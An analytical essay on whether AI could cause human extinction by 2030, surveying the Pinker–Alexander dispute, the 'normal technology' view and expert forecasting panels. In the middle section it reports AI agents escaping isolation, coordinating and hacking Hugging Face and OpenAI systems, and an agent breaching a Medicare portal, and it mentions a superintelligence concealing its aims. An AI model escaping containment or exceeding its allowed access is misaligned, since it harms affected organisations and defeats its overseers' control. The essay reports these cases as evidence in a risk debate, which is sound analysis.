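Pinker has doubted extinction scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him on X to a public debate on the subject. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He still considered most of the scenarios "preposterous", including the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

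Pinker's central argument, in the passage that Alexander quotes from the letter, is that people who fear superintelligence mistakenly treat intelligence as an amount of power. He says they place animals, dull people, clever people and AI on a rising scale, then extend it to a machine that knows everything. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some kinds of problem well and others badly. He adds that no system can know more about the world than observation and experiment allow.

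If he is right that intelligence is a set of particular skills, then "smarter than us" doesn't imply "able to overpower us". Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* applies a similar objection to a comparison Bostrom made on American radio in 2015. Bostrom said that people have power over other animals because of their intelligence, that machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful relative to us, and that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do. The essay objects that the comparison leads listeners to picture themselves as helpless without specifying which abilities would put us in the gorilla's place. Speakers go from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", and each step needs its own evidence.

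The limit on knowledge matters more for the date, because experiments take time. To find out whether a new drug is safe, for example, somebody has to give it to patients and wait. Suppose a research project takes people five years, half of it spent thinking and half spent waiting for results. An AI that thinks fifty times as fast would cut the thinking from two and a half years to about 18 days, but the project would still take just over two and a half years, about half the original time. Making the AI another thousand times faster would save less than three more weeks.

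This is one way in which extra intelligence can bring diminishing returns, a subject the commentator Richard Hanania discusses in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. A cleverer researcher can get around the problem by learning more from each experiment, running thousands of them at once, or replacing some with simulations. Pinker's point is therefore a better argument for delay than for impossibility, but with only four years left, a delay would be enough to make the 2030 prediction wrong.

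Pinker also says the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate and assumes an AI would pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised this part of the letter in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. The usual answer is instrumental convergence. Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that the theory requires neither consciousness nor a wish to dominate, only "competence aimed at a goal".

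This addresses the desire to dominate but not the single-mindedness. An AI that gives weight to many things, including its users' instructions to stop, has less to gain from seizing everything. How far training produces such AIs is an empirical question that Clark's argument can't settle.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's case only makes sense if machines come to have real wants. It criticises them for dismissing the question of whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, a question it considers important for predicting what an AI will do. Stockfish beats every human player whether or not it wants anything, which suggests that a machine doesn't need real wants to pursue a goal effectively. But it does nothing to prevent anybody from closing it, so being very good at reaching a goal doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous.

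According to IT之家, Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release them so recklessly. He considers bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints serious dangers, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. But he thinks talk of the end of the world does nothing to reduce these dangers.

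### Alexander's reply

Alexander soon answered with an open letter of his own, in which he says his argument doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He says it requires only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model in this series will surpass human beings. This may be enough to show that superhuman AI is coming. To argue that it will cause extinction, he also has to show that such an AI could overpower people who resist it, and to argue that this will happen by 2030, he would have to say when GPT-9 or its equivalent will exist.

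Alexander then turns to Pinker's record. The two had argued about language models by email in 2022, along with Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and he and Alexander by its abilities. Marcus had found, for example, that GPT-3 failed to give the right total when one trophy was added to two on a table. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models of the day couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

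Alexander concludes that each generation will probably be better than the last. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling reason to expect that just below human ability. The record supports him on that, and Pinker has conceded part of it. This is a good reason to discount Pinker's future guesses about what models won't be able to do. It is a weaker reason to discount his view of extinction, since someone can be wrong about arithmetic in language models and still be right about what a superhuman one could do to us. The lack of a reason to expect a plateau just below human level is also not a reason to expect AI far above that level within four years.

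Alexander argues partly from psychology that intelligence is a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this *g*. Alexander cites studies that find something similar in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, by his account, one factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare them. The tests ranged from grammar to trivia to software engineering. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar idea to combine many benchmarks into one capability score.

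These findings make it reasonable to say that one model is more intelligent than another, and they count against the strictest reading of Pinker's view. But a factor like this describes only tested abilities. Athletes who run fast also tend to jump far, so a statistician could extract a general factor of athletic ability from their results, but a faster runner still can't fly. Good scores in grammar and programming don't show how well a model would do at seizing a defended power station.

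Today's AIs are also uneven, far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which is roughly what we would expect if Pinker is right. Alexander agrees that they are uneven now but expects this to pass, because if AI keeps improving, even its weakest skills should eventually overtake ours. A forecast about 2030 depends heavily on when that happens. If killing everyone takes ten abilities, and AI has nine of them by 2028 but gains the tenth only in 2035, it couldn't kill everyone by 2030. Pachocki's remark that an AI only has to surpass *enough* human capabilities counts against this argument, since the weak spots might not be among the abilities it needs. Nobody can say whether they are without a list of the abilities required, and Marcus says he has never seen a convincing account of that kind.

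Alexander's last point draws on a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that machines could never be larger than humans. They argued that size isn't one quantity, because some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat. Alexander says Pinker makes the same mistake about intelligence. The word "bigger" is vague in close cases, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

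The joke works because a cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than any person. Alexander also mentions a snake, which can be dozens of feet long but only a few inches tall. Arguing over the definition of intelligence will look silly if the AI of 2030 resembles the cruise ship, but Pinker's description will have been more useful if it resembles the snake, with enormous advantages in some respects and serious gaps in others. We can't tell from the analogy which to expect. These points also don't address Pinker's claim about experiments, because a model can outscore everyone on tests and still have to wait for the results of a trial.

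In November, Pinker (2026) published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, but has attached no dates to those odds. The two men are therefore mostly arguing about whether AI could ever cause human extinction, and Alexander could win on every point and still think 2030 is too soon.

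Alexander and Pinker are also closer on policy than the tone of their quarrel suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, observes that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if Alexander were right about intelligence. The two Princeton researchers set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool that people can control, and that its effects will arrive only as fast as human institutions change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

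"AI as Normal Technology", a paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and firms, professions and laws reorganise around them. Methods may improve every few months, but the later stages usually take years or decades. The paper's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and changed how people worked in them.

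Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked good in its developer's tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators ask for more evidence before they trust the next product.

The same caution is meant to protect people from a misaligned AI. A system has to prove reliable at less important work before anyone lets it run something important, and one that takes its orders too literally or ignores its users' wishes should fail at the less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on it. They prefer defences that work against many kinds of trouble, such as monitoring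 and strict limits on what a system may access.

This sceptical argument bears most directly on the date. If AI needs a decade or more to spread through armies, factories and power grids, then extinction will not happen by 2030 through any route that depends on people handing control of them to AI. The scenario in *AI 2027* follows such a route, with officials coming to rely on the AI and two governments building a robot economy, all in about two years. Someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's history of technology will find this rapid adoption harder to believe than the superintelligence. A defender of the scenario could reply that countries at war, or afraid of war, have reorganised their industries much faster than factory owners adopted electric motors.

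A dangerous system can do harm before anyone adopts it, and the events of July 2026 are the best evidence for this. Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI was running many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found ways to communicate and coordinate that the company had not expected, got out, and hacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. No customer had adopted these agents and no regulator had approved them, so the slow institutions in Narayanan and Kapoor's account had no chance to slow them down.

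An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as it is ready. If recursive self-improvement happens, the early rounds could happen within one company while hospitals are still testing products from two years before. The normal-technology argument, which relies on slow adoption, is therefore much stronger against a gradual handover of power to AI than against a sudden escape from human control.

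But an agent that can escape doesn't necessarily have the means to kill everyone. The July agents broke into computers over a network, and networks are the only part of the world that software can reach without help. In another incident, an OpenAI agent breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Zack Korman (2026) takes that breach as a sign that the real danger is mundane, and he thinks the companies' fixation on a future "machine god" is making it worse. Both his reading and the more alarmed one fit the facts. The incidents show that companies can lose control of their agents before release, but they don't show what a much more capable agent could do.

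Self-improvement has physical limits too. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI (not the Princeton researcher), expects AI to start improving itself within a year. In an interview with Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, he said that the process "still needs to build data centers", which take time and which somebody has to pay for. He also expects many competing AIs, so that no single one dominates. His point about data centres is a good objection if an AI would need far more computing power than already exists, but a weaker one if better algorithms can get large gains out of the chips that companies already have.

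### Rejecting the date and rejecting the danger

People who say that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 may be rejecting the deadline, the danger or both, and these positions are easy to confuse. Talking Points Memo, a US political news site, quoted a separate post in which Marcus disagreed with Coxon "around timing" but called his account of how the two companies think plausible. The site took him to mean that the warning itself was too early but "not implausible". Marcus rejects the date, but he also thinks that nobody has made the case for extinction at any later date. He hasn't claimed to prove that it could never happen.

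Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is strongest against predictions of extinction by 2030 and weaker against later dates, since forty years would be long enough for even a slow technology to spread. However, they expect people to use the extra time to keep AI under control, so they are not simply predicting the same disaster at a later date.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, rejects the danger even though, according to Mounk's introduction in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he has argued that we may already have something like AGI. Kaplan won't say that extinction by AI is impossible, but he ranks it with aliens landing tomorrow, and he considers biological warfare and nuclear war the real existential risks. He thinks people worry about extinction by AI mainly because of science fiction. Even if the fear did start there, it could still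 be justified.

Prakash Narayanan goes further, telling Shapira that the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero", although elsewhere in the same conversation he allowed up to 5%. The figures may differ because of how he defines doom. He gives a 5% chance that every human body will have been discarded for a silicon one by 2050, and apparently doesn't count that as doom. Whether it would be extinction depends on whether people would survive the transfer, which is a question about personal identity rather than AI.

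Others answer without giving a date. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) report that three of the five experts asked said no. Five people are too few to show what experts in general believe, but a "no" to that question rejects the risk at any date, not only by 2030. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects to the question itself. It argues that the fault in Coxon's and Hubinger's claims is their framing rather than their numbers, and it repeats the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about who gets treated as an expert in the news.

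The same news should therefore change these people's views by different amounts. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would be a problem for anyone whose confidence depends on superintelligence being far away. It should hardly trouble Kaplan or Prakash Narayanan, who already accept rapid progress and think it harmless on this scale. Marcus would need a convincing account of how AI would kill everyone before he changed his mind. Narayanan and Kapoor would have more reason to reconsider if an AI that nobody had adopted did serious damage in the physical world. If humanity survives to January 2031, that will fit all their views, but it will be only weak evidence that the danger was never real, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 would also have predicted that.

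## The case that no meaningful probability can be given

Neither Jurkovic, who put the odds at a coin flip, nor Prakash Narayanan, who put them at "literally zero", reached his number by a method that somebody else could repeat. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who see AI as a normal technology, think this is true of every such number in the debate. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In 2026 they republished the essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology, with a new introduction in which they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous.

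They worry that a minister who hears "10%" will treat it like an insurer's figure for car crashes, which comes from a tested method. They don't accuse anyone of lying, and they don't object to forecasting itself. They think numbers are usually a good thing, and Arvind Narayanan advises an expert panel on AI run by the Forecasting Research Institute. People who take the danger seriously sometimes concede that estimates of extinction risk lack a tested method. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long survey of AI's dangers, says there is no standard way to calculate p(doom).

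### Where a probability could come from

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. Forecasters have no civilisations that built superintelligence to count, so they use other reference classes, such as extinct animals or past industrial revolutions. Narayanan and Kapoor think these are no help in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

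The estimate can also depend on which collection is chosen. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that none of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. The problem remains even if the number is called a personal opinion. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that anyone judging a one-off event must still decide what kind of event it is.

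A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. Similarly, astronomers can use the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have seen to estimate how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests.

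AI has no equations like these. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to estimate the risk without them by splitting it into a chain of premises and giving each a probability. In May 2022 its author put the total for existential catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, but he calls the numbers unstable and subjective. He also warns that adding premises tends to lower the total, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain. Someone who gives every step 90% gets 59% from five steps and 35% from ten. The total can therefore depend on how many steps the argument is divided into, which was not true of Bethe's answer.

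The only remaining basis for a probability is judgement. We often trust people who can't explain their forecasts if they have been right before, so it matters whether a good record on other questions is any evidence that someone can forecast extinction.

### Why a good record on ordinary events isn't enough

Forecasting tournaments often use the *Brier score*. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract it from the forecast, and square the result. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a rare disaster a 0.1% chance, another gives it 1%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores are:

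0.001² = 0.000001

0.01² = 0.0001

The Brier score squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001, a difference of 0.000099. In an election, a forecaster who gave the winner 70% scores 0.09 and one who gave the winner 60% scores 0.16. That difference of 0.07 is about 700 times as large. A forecaster could therefore overestimate the probability of 700 such disasters tenfold and make up the loss by giving one election winner 70% instead of 60%.

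Under another rule, the *logarithmic score*, a forecaster's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who said 0.1% gets a penalty only 0.009 smaller than one who said 1% if the disaster doesn't happen, but 2.3 larger if it does. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that unsure forecasters have a reason to give the high end of their range.

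I'm not convinced that this inflates the numbers, because someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million should say about 0.5%. Across many such cases, disasters would happen about that often. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to apply the 2.3 penalty, so a forecaster who cared only about their score on that one question would do best by saying zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more extreme example, in which two forecasters, F and G, know the true odds of everything, but G never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure of seeing F score better. But F and G answer different questions in this example, so chance differences between their questions hide most of the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all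 about events with true odds below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Researchers could conceivably collect that many, but they would learn who is good at predicting floods and bank failures, and that skill might not extend to superintelligence.

*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, suggests a more relevant test. Questions about AI progress are settled within months or years, and we can trust people less about AI's future if its progress keeps surprising them. This is sensible, but the best attempt so far to link the two kinds of forecast found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on settled questions and their views on long-term risks. That result, reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, is based on the 38 questions scored so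 far, out of 172, from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants.

Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and some were about things that barely changed, such as the use of bioweapons. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. More questions might reveal a link between forecasting accuracy and p(doom). For now, a good forecasting record gives little reason to prefer one person's p(doom) to another's.

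### Claims that nobody can check

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued more broadly in a report carried by Scripps News that scientific claims need to be falsifiable "to avoid the nature of religious arguments". The report compares predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. People can assess that promise by asking whether Musk's company has a working vehicle or a lander. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone writes laws about extinction.

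Soares thinks such details are irrelevant, since a superintelligence would find methods people can't imagine. He may be right, but his claim is very hard to test, because whenever an engineer rules out one way of killing everyone, Soares can say the AI would use another.

However, Khlaaf's standard is too strict for probabilities. A dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain. We trust weather forecasters because it rains on about 30% of the many days when they say 30%, but extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be checked this way. *Not Even Wrong* asks what outcome would show that a p(doom) of 30% was mistaken. No outcome would, and the same is true of a p(doom) of 0.01%, because the only forecast that extinction would refute outright is zero.

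The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), a book on prediction, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses rather than facts, and that what we want affects what we expect. She thinks the wide spread of estimates shows that we are clueless, but also that superforecasters, whose estimates are low, are probably closer to the truth. If we were completely clueless, she would have no reason to prefer their estimates. She seems to mean that we know very little, but that some guesses can still be better than others.

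Véliz also worries that the forecasts may frighten the public into handing power to whoever promises safety, which she thinks would make things more dangerous. Forecasts about AI also depend on people's choices. Astronomers can give the odds of an asteroid impact on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because making an AI do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. Jurkovic at least stated the condition that no major slowdown takes place. Forecasters who give only a figure such as "10%" leave out what they expect governments and companies to do.

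Tim Harford described in the *Financial Times* on 23 September 2026 how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made pundits accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford wrote that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die.

Betting has the same problem, because anyone who bets on extinction can't collect if they're right. The economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying the pessimist in advance. According to Caplan (2017), he gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless misaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Doubling in thirteen years works out at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so Yudkowsky may have taken the bet as a fairly ordinary loan, and we can't infer from it that he thought extinction by then was as likely as not.

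Greg Colbourn's later bet is more revealing. As Caplan describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Colbourn took $250 with less than four years to go and agreed to repay $500 on the same date if the world hadn't ended. He is paying more than 18% a year above inflation, which is a lot unless he is seriously afraid. But the bets only show what Yudkowsky and Colbourn believe, and they expire a year before the end of 2030.

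Harford mentions a more promising idea, forecasting smaller disasters. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that includes Tetlock, has AI systems estimate the odds of AI causing losses that start at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People would survive such disasters and could check the forecasts. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why this may not help much in estimating the risk of extinction. A trend in deaths from today's AI would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe only today's AI. A large asteroid is a bigger version of a small one, but a superintelligence that hid its aims until it was ready to act might cause no small disasters first. We could still learn from forecasts of smaller disasters how careless companies are and how often people use AI as a weapon.

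### Deciding without a number

Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of the fallacy of concluding "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Cowen had written that nobody can foresee the results of radical technologies, and had called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility". Alexander asks what percentage "distant" means. The Metaculus manager makes the same complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor's use of "negligible", and cites a study in which 23 NATO officers disagreed widely over what such words mean.

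Percentages don't always communicate better, though. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Even Narayanan and Kapoor use a number to criticize hers. They say 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which would put their own cut-off near 0.015%.

Giving a risk as a number also lets people find mistakes that the word "negligible" would hide, as an example from the Metaculus manager unintentionally shows. The manager imagines someone who puts extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the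 person's total.

Total uncertainty isn't enough to set a probability for extinction by a given date. Alexander overreaches when he says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. Someone who knew nothing would then have to give 50% to extinction by the end of 2028 and also 50% to extinction by the end of 2030, which would leave a probability of zero for extinction in 2029 or 2030.

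Governments still have to choose whether to act. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that when we can't avoid a choice, we have to work with rough expert judgements because there is nothing else. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman guessed about one in 100. Two of the shuttle fleet's 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' guess was much better. But the engineers knew the shuttle well, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

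We can sometimes infer a probability from a decision. Suppose a treaty would cost the world a trillion dollars and halve the risk of extinction by 2030. If we value each of eight billion lives at a million dollars, the treaty is worth signing when the risk is above one in 4,000. A government that refuses to sign seems to have put the risk below that, even if its ministers never discussed a number, but it might instead have doubted that the treaty would halve the risk.

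Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk. Aryeh Englander, replying to them on AI Snake Oil, an earlier home of their blog, asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. I think this is their weakest point. They would do better to rely on their political argument that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on guesses it can't justify to them. Price instead puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could kill everyone, and no rule for scoring forecasts can settle which side should bear that burden.

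Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help whether the risk is large or tiny. *Not Even Wrong* notes that governments already pay for pandemic preparations without an agreed probability for the next pandemic. This approach works for cheap measures, but a long ban on AI development would be very expensive. A ban could make sense if the probability of extinction were 10%, but hardly if it were one in a million, so governments considering one would have to judge which figure is nearer.

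Yudkowsky dislikes exchanging p(doom) figures. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. We would learn more from their answers about how they think AI works, although people would still need some idea of the odds to decide whether the policy was worth its drawbacks.

### Whether a 2030 deadline makes the claim testable

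Forecasts of extinction by 2030 can be checked soon, but survival would be weak evidence for choosing between low forecasts. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible today, and one puts extinction by 2030 at 10% while the other puts it at 0.1%. If humanity is still alive on 1 January 2031, the second forecaster would be favoured by only about 53 to 47, because the first gave survival a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. Survival would count for more against higher forecasts. It would favour the 0.1% forecaster by about two to one over an equally credible forecaster who had said 50%, and by about twenty to one over one who had said 95%.

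The 2030 deadline is more useful for testing predictions about the steps that would have to come before extinction. Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill us by 2030 presumably expects AI to automate most AI research before then. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting milestones like this if they are meaningfully defined. They once agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in maths, physics and computer science.

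The 2030 deadline also weakens the claim that no probability can be given. Nobody needs a reference class to say that AI almost certainly won't kill everyone next week, because we know roughly what present models can do and a week is too short for much to change. This kind of knowledge is less useful for later dates, so for the year 2100 I think Narayanan and Kapoor are close to right. For 2030 it can support a rough range, though not a figure as exact as 10%, and the range should narrow as the deadline approaches. If AI still can't do research without human help in the middle of 2030, even Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the risk for the rest of that year is close to zero, and explain why.

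## What surveys and forecasting panels have found

Several research groups have asked experts and forecasters about 2030. The estimates range from one in a million to more than one in five, mostly because the groups asked about different events. The lowest is for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, and the highest is for AI causing at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The best-known surveys of AI researchers didn't use 2030 as a deadline, so their results don't include a probability for that date.

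### The only forecast of extinction by 2030

Of these studies, only the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about both the event and the date in Coxon's claim. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts alone, argued about them in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants were asked for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity, or leave a world population of under 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

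The 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million, for human extinction from AI by 2030. The 29 AI experts' median was 200 times higher, at 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Spreading Hubinger's ten-year figure evenly over the ten years gives 4.4% by 2030, about 220 times the experts' median.

Both groups placed nearly all of the risk of extinction from AI after 2030. The AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3%, with less than a hundredth of that risk falling before 2031. The superforecasters put it at 0.38% by 2100, the figure that The Irish Times cites, and at almost zero by 2030. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times more likely than AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times more likely than nuclear weapons to do so by 2050. Their low figure for 2030 therefore largely reflects when they thought AI might cause extinction.

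The organisers couldn't wait to score forecasts for dates after 2030 against outcomes, so they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The five AI experts who made the best predictions of this kind gave a median probability of 0.0003% for extinction by 2030, much closer to the superforecasters' median than to that of the other AI experts. But someone can be good at predicting other people's opinions without being good at forecasting extinction, and Hadshar says there is too little evidence to tell whether the two skills are related.

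The tournament's age is a bigger problem. Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of the forecast period has passed without a disaster, which should lower the figure for 2030, but AI has also improved faster than they expected, which should raise it.

### Forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its members as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a disaster that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years.

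The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe, rather than extinction, at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both catastrophe and extinction, so the ratio between their answers gives a rough way to convert one forecast into the other. The AI experts put catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% and extinction at 0.02%, about 17 times lower. Dividing the new panel's 0.3% by 17 gives a little under 0.02%, or roughly one in 6,000. The superforecasters' ratio was 100 to one, which would give about one in 33,000. The ratio may have changed since 2022, and the new panel might not agree with either group. For 2100 the experts' ratio was only four to one, presumably because an AI that had already killed a tenth of humanity would have longer to kill the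 rest.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel for forecasts that assumed either slow or rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of catastrophe by 2030 as 0.08% in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one. This is a more than twelvefold increase, although the institute describes it as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100.

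These numbers suggest how much of the risk by 2030 depends on fast progress. The panel also considered a moderate scenario, which we can treat as being as safe as the slow one. If *w* is the chance of rapid progress, then:

1% × *w* + 0.08% × (1 − *w*) = 0.3%, so *w* ≈ 0.24

On that assumption, about four-fifths of the risk by 2030 comes from the one-in-four chance of rapid progress. This is only a rough check, because medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other the way one person's beliefs would be. If moderate progress is more dangerous than slow progress, the implied chance of rapid progress is lower.

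Even the 1% is low for a world with AI that can outdo the best humans. This may be partly because the scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, so such a system might appear only months before the forecast period ends. The same experts gave a 5% chance by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid. Some also expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

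The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford mentioned, asks AI models a similar question. The institute launched it on 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on Epoch AI's capability index, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

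According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the four models make new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and returns its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute then takes the median, which is the average of the middle two forecasts, so one extreme forecast has little effect.

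On 10 September, the median forecast was a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 1.1% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause. The models' forecast for AI was only 0.01% for the first twelve months, which leaves 0.46% for the following three and a quarter years. That is around 0.14% a year, or 14 times the first-year risk. This rising risk fits Coxon's remark that there is currently no risk of extinction much better than an even spread would, though the total is far below what Hubinger's figure would suggest.

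The institute also asked the models to forecast how capable the best AI would be in March 2027, and then to assume that progress reached the upper quarter of their forecasts. Under that assumption, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, at about 0.67%.

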